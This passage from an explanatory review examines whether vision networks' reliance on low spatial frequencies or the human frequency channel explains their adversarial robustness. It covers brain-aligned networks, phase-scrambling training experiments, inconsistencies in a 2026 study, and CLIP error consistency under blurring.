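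Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias, and width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in it. But among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels. Channel width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in their robust accuracy. That result came from an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1, more than six times the usual 4/255. At 4/255, channel width no longer correlated significantly with their robust accuracy, perhaps because even weak adversarial training was enough to resist the attack.

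Gavrikov and Keuper also found wider channels after adversarial training. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had a channel 5.7 octaves wide, and some adversarially trained versions exceeded 7. The centres of the tested bands span only six octaves, so a width of 7 mostly means that the network is about equally sensitive to noise at all the tested frequencies. These results show that a network can become robust without a narrow channel, but not whether narrowing the channel would help.

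### Networks aligned with human brain activity

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained networks that allowed a more direct test. They used brain scans of a person who had viewed about 9,800 photographs. The scans covered seven regions of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that supports object recognition, from V1, where the stream starts, to the temporal-occipital area (TO).

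For each region, they first trained a network to predict the brain's response to any image. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify ImageNet photographs and to reproduce the predicted response from the same internal features. Robustness rose along the stream, as alignment with V1 or V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and TO helped most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and on CIFAR-100, though the gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller. Networks aligned with random or mismatched responses were about as fragile as an ordinary network, so the extra training task alone doesn't explain the gains. But TO had the cleanest recordings, which may account for some of its lead.

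*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), from the same group, examines why alignment helped. The researchers attacked these networks with PGD at 4/255 and measured the share of each perturbation's energy in each frequency band. They then computed the rank correlation between the change in each band's share and the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the networks in the same order.

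| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Robustness correlates best with the human channel, but it also correlates well with low frequencies. The correlations come from only ten networks, seven aligned and three controls. They also aren't independent, because the shares add up to 100%, so a drop in the highest octave raises the share of some other band. The results are therefore compatible with a benefit from low frequencies, from the human channel, from both or from neither.

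### Training with scrambled phases

To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and altered some of the training images. They left the amplitude of every grating unchanged but scrambled the phases outside a chosen band. If a grating has phase φ and the random replacement is φᵣ, its new phase is the angle of

M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ)

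The mask M sets how much of the original phase is kept at each frequency. The phase is unchanged at M = 1 and random at M = 0. At M = 0.8 it shifts by at most about 14 degrees, so a grating with that weight barely moves.

Edges form where gratings line up, so scrambling a frequency band destroys its outlines but keeps its energy. A network trained on scrambled images learns that the arrangement of detail in those bands is unreliable. Filtering only removes the detail, so it does less to train the network to ignore that detail when it is present. The amplitudes in the scrambled bands still show how strong the gratings are at each scale and orientation, which can help identify a texture.

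The weak version of each condition altered about 30% of the training images. The strong version altered 50%, except in the mixed-blur condition, where it altered 80%. The researchers trained five networks for every version. They tested the networks with PGD on ordinary images at seven L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and measured robustness as the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

| Phases left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
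|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still in the strong version |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a blur of σ = 1.5 pixels passes | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a mixture of blurs passes | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 in others | Lower |

The third and fourth conditions use the curve of a Gaussian blur as the mask, without blurring the image. Their settings match the blurs used by Li and colleagues and by Jang and Tong, whose robustness gains might have come from the part of the human channel that a blur preserves. At σ = 1.5 on a 224-pixel image, the mask falls from 0.5 at 28 cycles per image to 0.25 at the channel's centre. If the human channel were responsible for those gains, the condition that preserved all of it should have worked best, but it reduced robustness.

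Perturbation energy rose in the targeted bands, so the training did change the networks as intended. Reliance on the human channel therefore doesn't seem to cause robustness, even though the two were almost perfectly correlated in the brain-aligned networks.

The last condition tested whether the two bands help only in combination. It raised perturbation energy in both bands and produced the frequency profile most similar to that of the brain-aligned networks, but the networks in this condition were still less robust than ordinary ones. Two networks can therefore have much the same frequency profile and differ in robustness, probably because the profile shows where in the spectrum a network is sensitive but not which patterns it responds to there.

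The margin argument is one possible explanation for the harm. If amplitude falls as 1/f, a grating at the centre of the human channel has about one twentieth the amplitude of one at 2 cycles per image. Scrambling the coarse phases makes a network rely less on large brightness differences and more on smaller ones, which an attacker can overturn with a smaller perturbation.

### How much of the gain low frequencies explain

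The networks in the table were trained from scratch, whereas the brain-aligned ones started from pretrained weights. For a fairer comparison, the researchers retrained the two most successful low-frequency versions the same way as the brain-aligned networks.

The version that kept only phases below 3.5 cycles per image shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the brain-aligned networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The mixed-blur version shifted up to four times as much, but it was about as robust as the network aligned with the lateral-occipital area (LO), which had shifted only slightly.

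The second result is more favourable to low frequencies than the researchers' word "modest" suggests. Alignment with LO gave more robustness than alignment with V1, V2 or V4, and the mixed-blur network was as robust as the LO-aligned network without using any brain data. But if robustness rises in proportion to the shift towards low frequencies, that shift explains only a quarter of the gain from LO alignment, because the LO-aligned network shifted a quarter as far as the mixed-blur network and gained just as much robustness. Low frequencies could explain more if the first small shift brought most of the benefit. Checking this would require testing networks with small shifts.

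The robustness gain from low-frequency reliance also depends on how the training images are altered. None of the networks trained on filtered images, rather than phase-scrambled ones, was more robust than an ordinarily trained network. Filtering also shifted the networks' frequency reliance less precisely. The version meant to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image increased its reliance most in other octaves.

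### Disrupting one band

The researchers also reversed the masks, scrambling the phases in one band during training and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness, and scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image lowered it more. This is some of the better evidence that coarse structure contributes to robustness.

The two disruptions weren't equally large, though. If power falls as 1/f², the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image hold about 27% of an image's energy between 1 and 112 cycles, and the human channel holds about 15%, so the first disruption affected nearly twice as much energy. The researchers also point out that networks could have compensated by relying more on the finest detail. In that case, some of the harm would come from that reliance and not from the loss of the scrambled band.

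### Similarity to the brain and the geometric explanation

Frequency training might also fail because it doesn't make networks process images as the brain does. To check this, the researchers used 1,000 photographs that the person in the scanner had seen. For each network and brain region, they calculated how much the responses to each pair of photographs differed. They measured how well the network's differences matched the region's.

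Most of the frequency-trained networks were no more similar to V1, V4 or TO than an ordinary network. The strong mixed-blur version became slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but far less so than the brain-aligned networks. The comparison favours the aligned networks because they had trained on predictions of the same person's brain responses, but it still shows that changing a network's frequency preference does little to reproduce the other effects of alignment.

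*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* proposes that robustness depends on the geometry of a network's internal responses. As an object moves, turns or changes size, the responses to it form a continuous surface called an object manifold. In pixel space, the manifolds of different objects are tangled together. The ventral stream seems to untangle them in stages, until a flat boundary can separate different kinds of objects.

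The earlier Lipschitz bound, applied to internal responses, connects them to robustness. If a response lies at distance D from the boundary and has Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation smaller than D/K can change the predicted class. A network becomes more robust by moving the manifolds apart, which raises D, or by responding less to small changes, which lowers K. Neither change requires the network to rely on a particular spatial frequency.

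A preference for low frequencies could still emerge as a by-product of untangling manifolds. Features that help with untangling differ between objects but stay stable when one object moves slightly. Coarse features often do both, because small shifts barely change them.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that the loss of the brain-aligned networks changed more smoothly around each image, and that smoothness increased with alignment to later regions of the ventral stream, except for a slight dip at V2. They trained other networks with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights and also smooths the loss. At similar smoothness, the brain-aligned networks resisted perturbations made for an ordinary network better than the weight-decay networks did.

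This evidence doesn't yet establish the cause. A smooth loss near an image is nearly the same thing as robustness, so the two should rise together. Resistance to another network's perturbations may only mean that the two networks have different weaknesses. The 2026 study offers more direct support, reporting that giving networks the coarse geometry of human brain responses is enough to reproduce the robustness benefit qualitatively. But its experiments change frequency reliance, and the study leaves the geometric explanation for future work.

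### Two inconsistencies in the study

The study's results section reports that low-frequency training gave robustness similar to or slightly above that of ordinary training, but its methods section says that all the frequency-trained networks were similar or worse. The methods description probably comes from an earlier version of the experiments. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes training with filters and added noise and reports no improvement in any condition. The full study's methods section still mentions networks trained with added noise, although its main experiments use phase scrambling. The slight gains from phase scrambling therefore seem real, but filtering and added noise didn't reproduce them.

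The position of the human-channel mask is a more serious concern. The study gives the mask's centre as 4.5 octaves, in a formula that uses the base-2 logarithm of frequency in cycles per image. Taken literally, this puts the centre at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, outside the stated band of 28 to 56. A mask centred there would mostly preserve frequencies from 16 to 32, so the experiment would provide little evidence about the human channel.

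The more likely explanation is that the formula omits a factor of 1.75. Subramanian and colleagues count octaves up from their lowest noise band, at 1.75 cycles per image, so their value of 4.5 octaves means 1.75 × 2^4.5, or 39.6 cycles per image. The formula for the low-frequency mask has a similar mistake, giving the centre in cycles per image instead of octaves. The researchers also report that perturbation energy rose in the intended band, which would be unlikely if the mask were centred at 23 cycles per image. Their code is public, so others can check which centre they used.

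### Limits of the experiment

All the frequency-trained networks were ResNet-18s that classified images into 50 classes. Convolutional networks and transformers use different frequencies, and a thousand classes may require finer distinctions, so the balance between bands could change with another architecture or more classes. PGD was also the only attack used on the frequency-trained networks. A stronger attack might erase the slight low-frequency gains, but it probably wouldn't improve the result for the human-channel networks, whose accuracy was already lower.

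The robustness measure uses accuracy under attack without dividing by accuracy on clean images. If scrambling lowered a network's accuracy on clean images, that drop would explain some of its apparent loss of robustness.

The researchers changed only the training data, which shifts the frequency preference of the whole network at once. A single brain region contains neurons with many different preferred frequencies, and the structure of the visual system may fix some of those preferences. Building such preferences into individual units of a network might affect robustness differently. A blur layer builds in a preference for low frequencies, but it also changes the gradients available to the attacker.

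The experiment mainly tests whether a frequency preference is sufficient for robustness, not whether the brain-aligned networks' robustness depends on theirs. Testing that dependence would require aligning a network with TO while keeping its frequency profile ordinary, then measuring how much robustness remains. The same question is open for adversarially trained networks, which the study doesn't examine.

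### Human-like errors after blurring

Low-pass filtering can make a network's mistakes more human-like, which is different from making it robust. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested the effect on mistakes without retraining any network. They blurred the test images before giving them to a large CLIP model and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred images for 200 milliseconds. The images came from 17 experiments with distorted pictures, sketches, silhouettes and other unusual versions of objects.

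Their main measure is error consistency, which shows whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here, p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

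| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blur of σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Other researchers had adapted the image generator Imagen to classify pictures and suggested that learning to generate images might explain its human-like errors. Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, and doing the same to CLIP's input was enough for CLIP to exceed Imagen's error consistency. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the loss of fine detail largely explains the earlier result.

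Blurring raises error consistency partly by making CLIP less accurate. A classifier that never makes mistakes can't share any with people, so its error consistency is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. If the averages in the table came from one experiment, blurring would raise the raw agreement between CLIP and a person only from about 73% to 75%. The rest of the rise in κ would come from lower expected agreement.

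The best blur is also hard to reconcile with the human channel. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of σ = 2.5 halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles per image and leaves only 2% of it at 39.6 cycles per image, the centre of the channel. CLIP therefore made the most human-like errors after losing most of the band that people seemed to need in the masking experiment. Viewing time may explain the difference. Subramanian and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked, whereas a 200-millisecond view favours coarse structure. Wolff and colleagues show that the Gaussian blur that best matches human contrast sensitivity in such a brief view has about this width.

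None of this measures adversarial robustness, and Wolff and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks. Error consistency compares answers on a fixed set of images, while robust accuracy depends on the worst small change an attacker can find for each image. A network that matched a person's answer on every benchmark image would have an error consistency of 1 with that person, but its robust accuracy could still be 0 if tiny perturbations changed its answers. Conversely, a classifier that always answers "dog" never changes its answer under attack, but its mistakes have almost nothing in common with a person's.

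In trained networks, too, human-like behaviour and robustness do not always occur together. One ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's set was trained only on pictures with altered textures, which left shape as the main clue to the class. It had a shape bias of 0.81 and an accuracy of 12.3% under PGD, while the ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.21 and an accuracy of 18.4%. Another ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.5/255, had a shape bias of only 0.37 but an accuracy of 65.1% under the same attack.
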